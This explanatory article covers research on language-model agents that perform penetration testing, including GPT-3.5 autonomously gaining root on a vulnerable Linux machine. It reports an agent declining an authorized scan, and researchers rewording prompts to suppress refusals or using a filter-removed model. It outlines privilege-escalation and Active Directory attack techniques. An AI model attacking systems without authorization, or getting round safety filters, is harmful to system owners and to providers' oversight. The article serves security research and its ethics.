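# "Getting pwn'd by AI", Happe and Cito's 2023 study of language models in penetration testing

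## What did Happe and Cito want to find out?

*Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023), by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien in Vienna, is a five-page exploratory paper about language models and penetration testing. Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt, and penetration testing is breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. Happe and Cito asked agent programs, which run a language model repeatedly on a task, to plan attacks. They also connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and had a script run the commands it proposed. They found the plans realistic, and GPT-3.5 repeatedly gained full control of the machine.

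Happe posted the paper online on 24 July 2023 and followed it with revised versions on 7 and 17 August. He and Cito presented it on 5 December 2023 in San Francisco at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, in a track called "Ideas, Visions and Reflections". Such a track is more for early ideas than for finished measurements. Happe (2026) still lists the paper as a "Vision Paper" in the slides of a later talk, *LLMs for Offensive Security*.

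### Breaking in with permission

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a system so that its owner can fix them before a criminal uses them. The client and the tester first agree on a scope, meaning which systems the tester may attack and for how long. In the next step, called enumeration, the tester finds out which programs the target runs, which accounts exist, and what looks out of date or carelessly configured. The tester then attacks the target and writes a report. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals for *Understanding Hackers' Work* and found that a typical penetration test takes one or two people and five to ten days of effort.

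Many tests of company networks skip the first break-in. The client gives the tester an ordinary computer or account inside the network, assuming a real attacker would eventually get one, and the tester sees how much more access they can gain from there. In most companies the target is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's accounts and computers, because whoever controls its administrator account controls the network.

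On a single machine, the equivalent goal is root, the Linux administrator account, which has full control. An ordinary account lets its user run most programs and change their own files, but not system settings or other people's data. Moving from a limited account to one with more rights is called privilege escalation. Attackers often need it because the first account they get into tends to have few rights.

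Happe and Cito organised their study around MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It has three levels. Tactics are goals, techniques are ways to reach a goal, and procedures are the exact steps an attacker takes. Suppose a tester has a limited account on a company's Linux server. The tactic is privilege escalation. One technique listed under it is abusing sudo, a standard Linux program through which an administrator lets chosen users run chosen commands with root's rights. The procedure is what the tester does on this particular server: check which commands the account may run through sudo, find a harmless-looking program among them that can open a command line, and use it to open one with root's rights.

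Happe and Cito assumed that a good AI helper should handle the whole range from broad to specific questions, and they based their two experiments on this assumption. For a broad question, a tester might ask how to attack Active Directory in general, and the answer should consist of tactics and techniques. For a specific one, the tester has already chosen a tactic, such as privilege escalation on a particular Linux system, and wants techniques and procedures that fit it.

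Happe and Cito chose ATT&CK as their yardstick themselves, rather than taking it from the people they hoped to help. None of their twelve interviewees mentioned it, which surprised them, and in the interview study they describe it as a taxonomy and not a full attack methodology. A model that can fill in all three levels can use the field's vocabulary, but picking the right entry at the right moment is a separate skill, and a catalogue offers little guidance on it.

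### Too few testers, and nobody to ask

Happe and Cito's practical motive was a shortage of security professionals. They cite the 2022 workforce study by ISC2, an association that certifies these professionals. It estimated that the global cybersecurity workforce had grown by 11.1 percent in a year, while the gap between the staff organisations needed and the staff they had grew by 26.2 percent. Penetration testers are a small part of that workforce, so the figures are better evidence of a general shortage than of a shortage of testers. In his 2026 slides, Happe again gives the lack of professionals as the reason for the work, and says that as a result too little testing gets done and the people who do it are overworked.

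The more interesting motive came from Happe and Cito's interviews with people who attacked customers' systems for a living and had at least four years in IT security. They first approached security companies, conference participants and finalists of public hacking contests, then asked each interviewee to introduce them to others. The semi-structured interviews opened with a fixed set of topics and then branched freely. They took place over video and lasted 55 minutes on average. The interviewees averaged nine years' work experience. Half worked mainly on web applications, and the rest on company networks, industrial systems or long covert exercises against whole organisations. The researchers stopped after the twelfth interview, when no new themes were coming up. They transcribed everything, labelled the passages independently, compared their labels and grouped them into themes.

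Interviews with twelve men, all from roughly Central Europe, cannot show how common a habit is among testers worldwide, but they can show how experienced testers think about their work. The interviewees repeatedly mentioned intuition. Asked how they decide where to look, they spoke of things that simply seemed off, and one believed "there is some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When the researchers pressed for detail, this intuition turned out to be largely memory. Testers look for weaknesses they have exploited before, mistakes they used to make as programmers, or trouble in features they consider hard to build safely, such as file uploads.

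Some of that memory comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which are practice targets built to be hacked. Solving a task usually means exploiting one specific weakness, and players often publish write-ups of how they did it. Several interviewees found that CTF skills helped in paid work and vice versa, and one said he had come across systems at work that he already knew how to attack from a CTF. Specialists in industrial systems, however, called the exercises introductory and shallow.

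This finding led Happe and Cito to ask whether testers could outsource part of their intuition to AI models. If a tester's hunches come largely from weaknesses seen or read about, and a language model's training text describes a great many weaknesses, then the model may have useful hunches too. Happe and Cito liken what GPT-3.5 retained from its training to what a tester brings from CTFs and earlier jobs. The comparison fits less well where interviewees drew on a client's habits, learned over years of working together, because a general model lacks that knowledge. To fill this gap, Happe and Cito suggested as future work that a tester might train a local model further on one client's data.

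Happe and Cito also concluded from the interviews that testers need a "sparring partner", their term for a colleague who offers alternative ideas when a tester is stuck. *Understanding Hackers' Work*, the published interview study, offers only modest support for such a general need. In the closest passage, which is about quality control, testers worry about overlooking something, and Happe and Cito interpret teamwork and asking colleagues as a way to widen the pool of experience, a "human checklist". The need is still plausible, because the same study found that most assignments occupy one or two people, so a tester who runs out of ideas may have no one available who knows the system.

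Happe and Cito also thought an AI sparring partner might help train novice testers. They inferred this from research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved efficiency most among low-skilled workers.

### Automating the work or assisting the worker

Happe and Cito's research question was "To what extent can we automate security testing with LLMs?" (LLM is short for large language model.) They then describe the paper as an exploration of whether such models can serve as sparring partners for security professionals. A model could do well at one of these and poorly at the other. A partner with one useful idea in five is valuable to a person who can recognise the other four as useless, but an unattended program will try all five and may get stuck on the second. Likewise, a program that takes over a machine by itself has not necessarily helped any tester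 to think.

Happe and Cito mostly describe AI as a way to assist human testers, and they expect a human in the loop to reduce the ethical problems of using it. When they sketch a future system that would combine planning with hands-on attacks, they add that "we do not want to automate the penetration-testing process" and that the aim is to give the human a single place to ask questions. But the script they built for the Linux machine runs the model's commands without consulting a human, and sends the output of each one back to the model to get the next.

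The talk's title in the conference programme has the same ambivalence between automating and augmenting: *Towards Automated Software Security Testing: Augmenting Penetration Testing through LLMs*. Happe's later descriptions mostly emphasize automation. *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, his project summary for an Austrian research grant, dates his work on "automating hacking work" to 2023 and lists interactive help for professional testers as something he still intends to investigate. His 2026 slides label the 2023 program an "Autonomous Prototype" and another team's PentestGPT an "Interactive Prototype". In the same slides, he recalls that "we wanted to use LLMs to help human pen-tester" and then asks what happens if the models replace the testers.

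According to *LLMs x Security*, in the documentation of hackingBuddyGPT, the open-source project that holds the prototype's code began on a rainy weekend when Happe asked himself whether language models can hack systems at all. The two experiments were built to answer that question. It comes before the questions of whether a model could replace a tester or work as a partner, because a model that cannot produce a workable attack is no use in either role. Neither experiment tested whether a stuck tester did better with the model's help. Instead, one of the authors, who had more than ten years of experience in the field, judged the output.

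The interviewees would probably have preferred the version that assists testers. Several told Happe and Cito that a fully automated tool cannot replace a tester, and one mocked the wish for a button that delivers a finished report. They liked small tools that each do one thing. People who test power plants and similar facilities also distrusted unattended attacks because a careless command there can have catastrophic effects. All of them were presumably thinking of their existing scanners, not language models, so their doubts are much better evidence of what testers wanted than of what a model could do.

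In the language-model paper, Happe and Cito decided for ethical reasons not to analyse attacks that set out to deceive people. In the interview study, they had named one such attack, personalised phishing, as a promising use of machine learning, because testers write these fraudulent messages by hand and tailor them to the recipient.

### What they had to work with

The tools belong to an early and short-lived stage of the technology. Happe and Cito used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in mid-2023. It ran on OpenAI's servers, and their script exchanged text with it. The version they used could handle about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words. The model kept nothing from one request to the next, so each prompt had to include everything it needed to take into account. The prototype simply put the output of earlier commands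 into each new prompt until the space ran out. A single long file listing on a Linux machine can use up most of that space. Happe counts limited prompt space among the common problems of what his slides call "The Early Days", along with models that were too weak for complex tasks and the awkwardness of connecting a model to a program that acts on its replies.

Agent programs were a few months old. The best known, AutoGPT, used a language model to turn a short instruction from the user into a list of smaller tasks. It could delegate those tasks to other agents, search the web and, if the user wished, ask for feedback as it worked. BabyAGI, a similar program, kept its tasks in a queue. One agent carried out the first task and stored the result, another added new tasks based on that result, a third sorted the queue by priority, and a fourth retrieved the stored information needed for the next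 task. All four agents used GPT-4 with different prompts, and the simplified version that BabyAGI's author released was about a hundred lines of code.

Such programs were meant to spare users from having to word prompts carefully, but the models behind them often produced plausible statements that were false ("hallucinations"). Happe and Cito cite research suggesting that outside information and automatic feedback reduce the problem. Their script got both from the Linux machine, because a command based on false information about the system would usually fail, and the failure would appear in the next prompt. The second experiment centred on this feedback loop, in which the model proposes a command, a program runs it and the output goes into the next prompt. The first experiment used the agent programs only for planning, and Happe and Cito listed joining that planning to the feedback loop as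 future work.

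## What did the models do in the two experiments?

### The plans

Happe and Cito gave AgentGPT, another of the new agent programs, the single broad goal of becoming domain administrator in an Active Directory. They didn't name a company or describe a network. AgentGPT produced a document listing types of attack.

Three of the attacks target passwords. In password spraying, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, to avoid locking any of them with repeated failures. Kerberoasting and AS-REP roasting both exploit Kerberos, the login protocol of Active Directory. The attacker obtains data encrypted with a key derived from an account's password, then guesses the password on their own computer, where there is no limit on attempts. The other three attacks exploit how administrators have set up the network. A badly configured certificate service may issue a certificate that lets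 an attacker log in as someone else. A server with "unconstrained delegation" can act on behalf of users who connect to it, so whoever controls the server can impersonate them. An attacker who can edit a group policy can change settings on many computers at once.

The researchers judged all six attacks realistic, feasible and common in penetration tests. In ATT&CK's terms, though, AgentGPT had supplied techniques without procedures. It had no network to examine, so it could not tell which attacks would work on a particular one. Even a model that knows the right technique can get the details wrong. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which reports later experiments with a practice Active Directory, lists as a near miss AS-REP roasting against the right server with the wrong domain.

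For the other planning task, Happe and Cito asked AutoGPT to plan an external penetration test of a real company, with the company's approval. An external test starts from outside the company's network. AutoGPT again proposed standard steps: scanning the network for vulnerabilities, collecting information about the company's users from public sources, and sending those users phishing messages. When the researchers pressed further, it went through the company's website and identified people an attacker might target. It declined to scan the network or carry out any phishing, which the researchers attributed to its ethical filters.

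Happe and Cito thought both plans would give a tester good feedback about possible attacks. They do not say which language model either program used, and they name GPT-3.5 only for the second experiment, so the plans are not evidence about GPT-3.5.

### The feedback loop

In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 started from a limited account on Lin.Security, a practice machine from 2018 with deliberate weaknesses. The researchers ran it as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. They wrote a short Python script, which later papers call Wintermute, to connect GPT-3.5 to it. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, describe the script as a single loop with no separate planner. Each round had four steps:

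1. The script sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that asked it to imagine being a user with few rights who was looking for ways to escalate privileges. The prompt included the output of earlier commands, as far as it fitted.
2. GPT-3.5 replied with a Linux command, and the script extracted the command from the reply.
3. The script ran the command on the target over SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely.
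4. The script recorded the output and added it to the next prompt.

Happe and Cito gained root with this simple structure. At the end of each round, their script also sent a second query. It showed GPT-3.5 the command it had just chosen and the resulting output, then asked what weaknesses these suggested and how someone might exploit each one. This produced more ideas for attacks, but only the first query was essential. GPT-3.5 refused the second query more often than the first, but those refusals did not delay the attack.

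Happe describes a successful three-command run in the README of *HackingBuddyGPT*, ipa-lab's public repository for the prototype's code. GPT-3.5 first proposed a command to identify the account it was working from, then one to list the commands that account could run through sudo. The account could start a command-line program with root's rights, so the third command did that, giving the script full control of the machine.

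Sudo usually requires users to enter their own password before it runs a command. The script, rather than GPT-3.5, entered this password automatically, because the researchers had stored it in the settings. This is reasonable in a test where the client provides an account. An intruder who got in without learning the password would have needed another route, unless the machine let the account use sudo without a password.

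Reaching root did not end the loop. The script's SSH software connected the person at the keyboard to the new command line, which nobody had planned. When that person closed it, the script resumed prompting GPT-3.5 for commands.

### What GPT-3.5 found and missed

Happe and Cito wrote that the script "was routinely able to gain root privileges", but they gave no success rate. In a follow-up study, Happe and colleagues wrote that the script in this experiment had succeeded "occasionally".

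GPT-3.5 usually went through sudo, as in the run above, either starting a command-line program directly or opening one through a harmless-looking program. It also often read the file that lists the machine's user accounts, looking for scrambled passwords. Modern Linux systems keep these in a separate file that ordinary users cannot read, but any user can read scrambled passwords stored in the account list and try to crack them. With a slightly different prompt, GPT-3.5 also made the target connect to an address the researchers had chosen and offer a root command line there.

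GPT-3.5 never exploited SUID programs, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. If root owns such a program and it can be turned to other uses, an ordinary user may be able to become root through it. GPT-3.5 asked for lists of these programs but did nothing with them. Happe and Cito took this as a sign that either the script or the model could not plan several steps ahead.

That may be part of the explanation, but the attack through sudo also takes more than one step, and GPT-3.5 managed it regularly. The SUID list may be harder to use than a sudo listing. A normal Linux machine has several SUID programs that are useless to an attacker, whereas a sudo listing shows what this particular account has special permission to do. In the follow-up study by Happe and colleagues, a human tester dismissed one SUID program on the grounds that "I've seen it on many systems", while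 GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, commonly tried every program on the list. da Silva and Westphall (2024), in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, summarise the 2023 result as a failure to perform multi-step exploitation, which is too broad because the successful sudo attacks took more than one step.

The script logged every command and its output, so Happe and Cito could check what GPT-3.5 based its suggestions on. Some were based on the machine's output. GPT-3.5 consistently proposed attacks through sudo after receiving a list of sudo permissions, and it proposed attacking weakly configured accounts after receiving the list of accounts. Other suggestions came from general knowledge, such as exploiting Dirty COW, a well-known flaw in older versions of Linux, which it proposed without first collecting any information about the machine. The researchers found that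 reasonable, since GPT-3.5 at least had the information that the target ran Linux.

The researchers reported that "pure and easily detectable" hallucinations were rare. The most common was a suggestion to run a ready-made attack script that did not exist. They thought GPT-3.5 had probably picked up the script's name from security write-ups in its training text. In one run, GPT-3.5 sensibly suggested linPEAS, an established enumeration tool, but gave a download address that did not exist. The researchers' observation does not cover less obvious mistakes, such as a plausible attack on a weakness that the machine did not have.

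Happe and Cito ran the script tens of times with the same opening prompt. The commands GPT-3.5 proposed, their order and the weaknesses it identified varied between single runs, but the results converged over longer runs or when they pooled several runs. They thought the variation came from GPT-3.5 focusing too hard on one aspect of the machine. Human testers do this too, and call it going down a rabbit hole, but they get better at avoiding it with experience.

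A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe. LinPEAS, by contrast, works through a fixed list of checks, so its user knows what it has covered. The researchers wondered whether less predictable behaviour might also give intrusion detection systems fewer patterns to recognise, but left that to future research.

Happe and Cito found it "eerie" to watch a simple loop gain root, even though they attributed the commands to pattern-matching rather than a deeper understanding of Linux. They compared the model to a colleague on the phone who can see very little of the system but has preconceptions about it. GPT-3.5 also gave good introductory explanations of the weaknesses when asked, which they thought could help with on-the-job training. These explanations may matter as much as the ability to get root when the model is used as a sparring partner.

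### The remedies they proposed

Happe and Cito suggested making better use of the limited prompt space by having a language model first reflect on each command's output, so that only the relevant findings went into the next prompt. They borrowed the idea from research on simulated game characters, in which a model summarises what each character has recently experienced. They also imagined keeping separate records of recent commands, security findings, and the sort of computer that would fit those findings. The last record could serve as a "reality check" on new suggestions and reduce hallucinations. Together with a compact history of what the tester had already tried, it would also help identify what else they might have overlooked.

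Their other main proposal was to join planning to execution. A tester could ask the combined system for more ways to attack an Active Directory, then ask how to escalate privileges on one particular machine, and the system would keep what it had learned about the target. In the 2023 experiments, AgentGPT only made plans, with no access to a network, while a separate script ran commands on a Linux machine without an overall plan. A planner might have led GPT-3.5 to return to the list of SUID programs it had left unused, or to abandon an unproductive line of attack. The researchers had not yet tested any of this.

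Happe and Cito also expected better prompts to help. They wrote theirs by hand and kept them mostly fixed. A language model might improve the prompts, with close human supervision because the subject is penetration testing. They wanted more research into the questions testers ask themselves as they work.

Finally, Happe and Cito wanted to compare OpenAI's model with models that run on a tester's own computer. Local models avoid cloud fees and keep a client's data in-house, and no provider checks what users ask for.

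### Refusals

GPT-3.5 had safety measures against malicious requests, but it rarely refused while Happe and Cito were developing their script, and small changes of wording made refusals even rarer. The low refusal rate made the researchers uneasy, because someone could easily use the same set-up on a real system.

AutoGPT declined to scan a company that had agreed to the test, while GPT-3.5 attacked a machine without being able to check whether the owner had consented. The comparison is loose because the two may have used different models, but it suggests that the filters reacted to how a request looked and depended little on whether the owner had given permission.

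*NYU CTF Bench* (2024) tested models on a collection of CTF tasks, and no model refused a task on ethical grounds. The researchers concluded that current models understand the educational context of such exercises. That is possible, but a filter that fails to recognise an attack would produce the same result, and the effect of rewording in the 2023 experiment fits this second explanation better.

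The Vienna researchers had no more trouble with refusals in their later work. Happe and colleagues noticed no filtering in their follow-up study, and Happe and Cito met no ethical guard rails in their Active Directory experiments, even though they used newer models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito audited what 54 papers on autonomous attack programs report about ethics. Nine of the papers describe deliberately getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the provider. Happe and Cito trace the practice of wording prompts to suppress refusals back to the field's two "seed papers", their own 2023 paper and the PentestGPT paper.

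In their audit, Happe and Cito credit their own paper with recognising the risk of misuse and protecting the test environment. They also record that they released the code openly, did not report the bypass to the provider and gave defenders no advice. The audit covers only what papers report, so researchers may have contacted providers privately. Still, if researchers treat a bypass as a routine part of getting a prototype to work, the company that could fix it may never hear of it.

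### The case for publishing anyway

Happe and Cito recognised that criminals could misuse automated tools like theirs, since the same technology can serve both defence and attack (the dual-use problem). They argued that nobody could keep this technology from attackers. Private companies and state-funded agencies were driving AI forward, and the researchers did not expect them to slow down. A provider can supervise a model on its own servers, but people can run other models themselves, and Meta's LLaMA had already leaked despite restrictions on access. The researchers estimated that an attacker could adapt such a model to malicious purposes for less than a thousand US dollars in rented computing. Chat models also require little technical education to use.

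Happe and Cito expected little help from regulation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, is clumsy to apply to software. Security tools had already raised the same problem. Commercial vendors try to vet their customers, but anyone can download open-source tools, and malicious actors end up using both. Happe and Cito therefore expected attackers to experiment with language models, including for fully automated attacks, and concluded that "this cannot be contained anymore". They thought defenders had to prepare and could use language models to do so.

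One part of the argument did not yet hold in practice. In their follow-up study, Happe and colleagues found that models people could run locally were not yet good enough at privilege escalation. The capable models ran on providers' servers, behind filters that users could bypass, so providers still had some control over them, though it was unlikely to last.

Even if secrecy will not stop attackers, publishing may not help defenders more than attackers. In the follow-up study, Happe and colleagues partly addressed this gap by releasing their recorded runs along with the code, so that defenders could learn to distinguish a language model's attacks from a human's.

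By 2026 the researchers put more weight on safeguards. In their March 2026 replication report, Happe and Cito say they want to make providers aware of what their models can do, and that future models "should include safe rails to prevent abuse". In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) expect the technology to favour attackers in the short term. Although they generally support models that anyone can download, they advise companies whose models have offensive abilities to keep them on their own servers, control access and check who their customers are. They admit that attackers can get around safeguards, but "at least they make attacking the system harder".

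This is compatible with the view that containment has failed, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attacker. The question in 2023 was whether restrictions could stop attackers from using language models, whereas restrictions in the 2026 ethics paper are a way to slow attackers down until defenders are better prepared or more reliable controls exist.

Happe and colleagues also qualify the hope in the 2023 study that a human in the loop would reduce the ethical problems. They say this oversight protects against accidents but not against criminals, who can approve every attack. They also warn that a published tool can become more dangerous without a change to its code if a user connects a stronger model. This applies to open prototypes like the one from 2023, so a prototype's current weakness is a poor reason to release it.

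Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Happe and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which an OpenAI agent broke into in July 2026. When the company investigated the attack, its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the company switched to a model that anyone can download and run.

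## How strong was the evidence, and did a controlled test confirm it?

Happe and Cito had more than one successful run, and one is enough to show that a language model can take over a Linux machine. They had much less support for broader claims. They published no success rate, connected only GPT-3.5 to the machine, and did not give a human tester or an existing attack tool the same task. No tester used the system on a job. The evidence for the plans from AgentGPT and AutoGPT is weaker still, because it rests on the researchers' own judgement. They did not ask outside testers to rate the plans or compare them with the advice in an ordinary penetration-testing guide.

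The paper was exploratory. Happe and Cito wrote of "promising initial results", left the comparison with other models to future work, and released their code so that others could repeat the experiment. An exact repeat may be impossible, though, because GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers and, as Happe, Kaplan and Cito noted in an early version of *LLMs as Hackers*, cloud-based models change over time.

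Other researchers were not much stricter. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers that describe 18 attack programs, including their own. They list no number of runs for four of the programs, among them the 2023 prototype and PentestGPT. In every paper, the authors themselves analysed what had gone wrong.

### One machine with several ways in

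Anyone can download the target machine, *Lin.Security*, from VulnHub, where its makers say they gave it "a number of vulnerabilities" that lead to root, from fairly easy to intermediate. An attacker needs only one of them, so a model that knows a single easy attack can succeed repeatedly. This seems to be roughly what happened. In their 2025 review, Happe and Cito explain that they later stopped using the machine because models always took the same "simple" paths through it. A model could succeed routinely on this machine and still fail on most others.

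The machine had also been public since 2018, and people had published solutions. *LinSecurity Walkthrough* (2018) is dated 14 August and *Lin.Security* (2018) is dated 17 September, so both had been online for about three years when GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. The second walkthrough starts from the same limited account as GPT-3.5 did, and its first step is to check what that account may do through sudo, which was also GPT-3.5's usual route.

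Happe and Cito had no way to find out whether GPT-3.5 had seen either walkthrough. The model does not seem to have recited them, since its commands varied from run to run and it sometimes proposed Dirty COW, an attack on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The second walkthrough states at the start that the kernel has no vulnerability. Checking sudo is a standard first step on any Linux machine, so the model could have known to do it without either walkthrough. General knowledge is therefore the likelier explanation, but an experiment on one public machine cannot rule out memorization. The difference matters to testers because a client's server has no published walkthrough that a model could have memorized.

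In their review, Happe and Cito recommend two precautions against this kind of contamination. Researchers can randomise the usernames, passwords and file paths each time they set up a test machine, so that a memorised solution no longer fits. They can also plant distinctive strings, called "canaries", in the benchmark to help reveal whether a model has trained on it.

### Twelve machines with one weakness each

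On 17 October 2023, less than three months after the first paper, Happe and colleagues posted the first version of *LLMs as Hackers*, which reported a better test. For the final version, which a journal accepted in October 2025, they used twelve purpose-built virtual machines, each secure except for one deliberate weakness. Three of the weaknesses involve sudo or SUID programs. Six involve passwords or login keys that are exposed, reused or easy to guess. One involves Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers and can give its users a way to gain root access. The last two involve scheduled tasks.

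Happe and colleagues took these types of weakness from training courses for testers. Two professional testers thought the selection representative of typical CTF challenges, a narrower claim than that it represents company servers. To limit contamination, the researchers built the machines from scratch, created new ones for every run and avoided hostnames that could identify the machines.

A run ended when the model gained root or after 60 rounds. In the standard set-up, the prompt could hold about 8,000 tokens, twice as many as in 2023. For comparison, a professional tester with seven years' experience spent roughly five minutes on each machine and could use the internet and any tools. The researchers also ran Traitor and pwncat-cs, two conventional programs that try known attacks automatically. They then gave the tester a one-sentence hint for each unsolved machine, and gave the models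 the same hints in separate runs.

| Attacker | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, summarised memory | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, command history | 4 | 8 |
| Llama3-70b, command history | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, command history | 2 | 6 |
| Traitor | 2 | not tested |
| pwncat-cs | 1 | not tested |
| Llama3-8b, command history | 0 | 2 |

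The unaided human score includes one machine where the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine. Without that case, the score would be eight, equal to GPT-4-Turbo's best. Traitor nearly succeeded on a third machine, but a person had to finish the attack by hand.

GPT-3.5 succeeded without help on two machines, both of the easiest kind. On one, the ordinary account could run any command through sudo, and on the other, root had the same password as the ordinary account. GPT-3.5 failed on the machine where sudo allowed only a particular program, which an attacker would have to misuse to gain root access, although it had regularly tried this kind of attack in 2023.

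The first experiment has no recorded success rate, so nobody can tell whether "routinely" or the later "occasionally" describes it better. "Routinely" may well be fair for that one machine, but the controlled test supports "occasionally" as a description of what GPT-3.5 could do in general. Unaided, GPT-3.5 failed on ten of the twelve machines and did no better than Traitor. The test did confirm that a simple loop around a language model can gain root, and the same approach worked considerably better with a stronger model.

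### Why memory and hints helped

GPT-4-Turbo improved most through a change that Happe and Cito had proposed in 2023. After every command, the program had the model update a short list of what it knew about the machine, instead of pasting old output into each prompt. With this change, GPT-4-Turbo solved eight machines instead of four.

The list saved space, averaging about 430 tokens, but that was probably not the main reason it helped. GPT-4-Turbo also used the update to analyze its findings. On the SUID machine, for example, it flagged one of the listed programs as unusual and possibly exploitable. The same change did not help weaker models. GPT-3.5 stayed at two machines, and Llama3-70b fell from three to one. GPT-4-Turbo also reached eight machines when it could keep up to 128,000 tokens of history and had 120 rounds, though it needed 100 rounds for one of them. At July 2025 prices, that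 run cost about $91, versus about $12 for the run with the summary.

Hints worked by narrowing the search. A Linux system has so many places to look that a model could use up its 60 rounds without reaching the right one, and most hints named the general area, such as a possible sudo misconfiguration. When told that there might be an exploitable SUID program, GPT-3.5 used one to gain root in three rounds. Happe and Cito had attributed its 2023 failure to exploit such programs to poor multi-step planning, but this result suggests that it could carry out the attack and had been failing to identify the opportunity. The result comes from a single run on a machine with no other weakness.

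The scores with hints overstate how well the models would do on a real job, because every hint was true. A real tester would have to work through a checklist of possible weaknesses, most of them absent. The hints for the two scheduled-task machines also named the vulnerable file or folder, not just a general area. When the researchers instead generated suggestions from the output of an ordinary enumeration tool, GPT-3.5's score rose only from two machines to three, and GPT-4-Turbo's from four to five.

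Happe and colleagues meant the hints to stand in for a human directing the model. They did not test whether a penetration tester works better with a model as a sparring partner, which reverses those roles.

### Where the models went wrong

The 2023 design relied on the machine's replies to correct the model's mistakes. In the follow-up's logs, this often failed. GPT-3.5 kept trying sudo on a machine where every attempt returned an error because the account was not allowed to use it. In another run, it repeatedly displayed a file containing root's password and even searched the file for that password, but never tried to log in with it. The human tester had the opposite problem, struggling with command syntax and with finding the right commands. This supports pairing the two, so that the human notices what matters and the model writes the commands.

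Attacks that required waiting were the hardest. Linux uses a scheduler called cron to run tasks at set times, often as root. An attacker who can edit a script that cron will run as root can add commands that will let them gain root access. They then have to wait for cron to run the script and come back to use that access. The wait was up to a minute on the test machines and can be hours on real ones.

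In one run without hints, GPT-4-Turbo had found and altered the script by round 21. It tried to use the result before cron had run, and failed. The attack later succeeded, but GPT-4-Turbo spent the remaining rounds investigating other scheduled tasks and never checked again. With a hint and the summarised memory, it altered the script in round 27 and gained root only in round 59, when a search for SUID programs turned up the one its attack had created. The researchers could not tell whether it had recognised the program as the result of its attack or had just repeated a routine check. The human tester set up a file that would change once cron had run, and watched it. Every model failed on the harder of the two scheduled-task machines, as did the human, who came close with a hint.

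### One attempt per machine

According to Happe and Cito's review, *LLMs as Hackers* has a sample size of one, so each score in the table is the total of twelve single attempts. They had already found in 2023 that their script's results varied from run to run. In the review, they recommend at least five runs per model, which their own study lacks, and a limit of at least 32 steps per run, which it easily meets.

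With so few attempts, luck could have affected the scores considerably. The twelve machines are not a random sample of such weaknesses, but if they were, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 14 to 61 percent for four successes and about 39 to 86 percent for eight, which overlap. The benefit of hints is better supported than any single score, because every model tested with hints solved more machines. The evidence for summarised memory comes from GPT-4-Turbo alone, though its score also rose from four to six when the researchers halved the space in the prompt.

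The human comparison is weaker evidence than the model scores. One person's result cannot establish what professionals in general would achieve, and five minutes per machine is a tight limit. Still, of the 18 programs in the review's comparison of methods, this is the only one with an entry for a human baseline.

Separating the weaknesses also makes the machines less realistic. Happe and Cito point out in the review that real attackers often have to chain several weaknesses together, that some attacks work only some of the time or crash the target, and that defensive software may respond. The 2023 machine offered several ways in, as real systems sometimes do, but it could not show which weaknesses GPT-3.5 was unable to exploit. The twelve machines can show this, but they test very little planning.

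### The same machines in 2026

The scores in the table come from an earlier generation of models. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) went back to the twelve machines to find out why small models did so badly on them, focusing on models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. They gave each model three attempts of up to 40 rounds on each machine, and counted the machine as solved if any attempt succeeded.

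Llama3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved one machine in twelve, or 8 percent. The researchers then added five aids, including a step in which the model analyses each output before choosing its next command, and a way to look up hacking reference material. With these aids and the hints, both models solved 67 percent, the same as OpenAI's larger GPT-4o with hints alone. With the aids but no hints, they solved only 17 percent, while GPT-4o solved 42 percent with neither. Llama3.1 70B, which needs more powerful hardware, solved 83 percent with both aids and hints.

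Counting the best of three attempts makes the models look more reliable than they were. When the researchers tested different combinations of aids on Llama3.1 8B, the best combination solved eight machines, but some in only one of three attempts. The analysis step helped most, which fits the earlier result with GPT-4-Turbo's summaries. Llama3.1 8B was the only model that refused requests, so Probst and colleagues used a version with the safety filter already removed.

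Probst and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. Without hints, none of the models solved any of the three machines on which a configuration file, the command history or a login key exposed root access. These models were weakest at supplying the intuition that Happe and Cito had hoped to outsource in 2023.

The best models no longer have this problem. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on each machine and left it to find the weakness itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gained root within 20 rounds in all 120 runs, including those on the scheduled-task machine, where both GPT-4-Turbo and the human tester had failed. Qwen3 4B, a small local model, succeeded within 20 rounds in 40.8 percent of its runs, and in 93.3 percent after the researchers trained it on similar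 machines. All eight of the trained model's failures were on the Docker machine, which had the one type of weakness they had deliberately left out of the training.

Contamination is harder to rule out now than in 2023 because the benchmark has been public for years. Normann and colleagues kept its passwords, file paths and vulnerable programs out of their own training data, but they could not control what Claude or the original Qwen3 had already learned. Probst and colleagues argue that the low scores of small models show that exposure alone is not enough for a high score. This is convincing for the small models, but it does not show how much exposure contributed to a perfect score.

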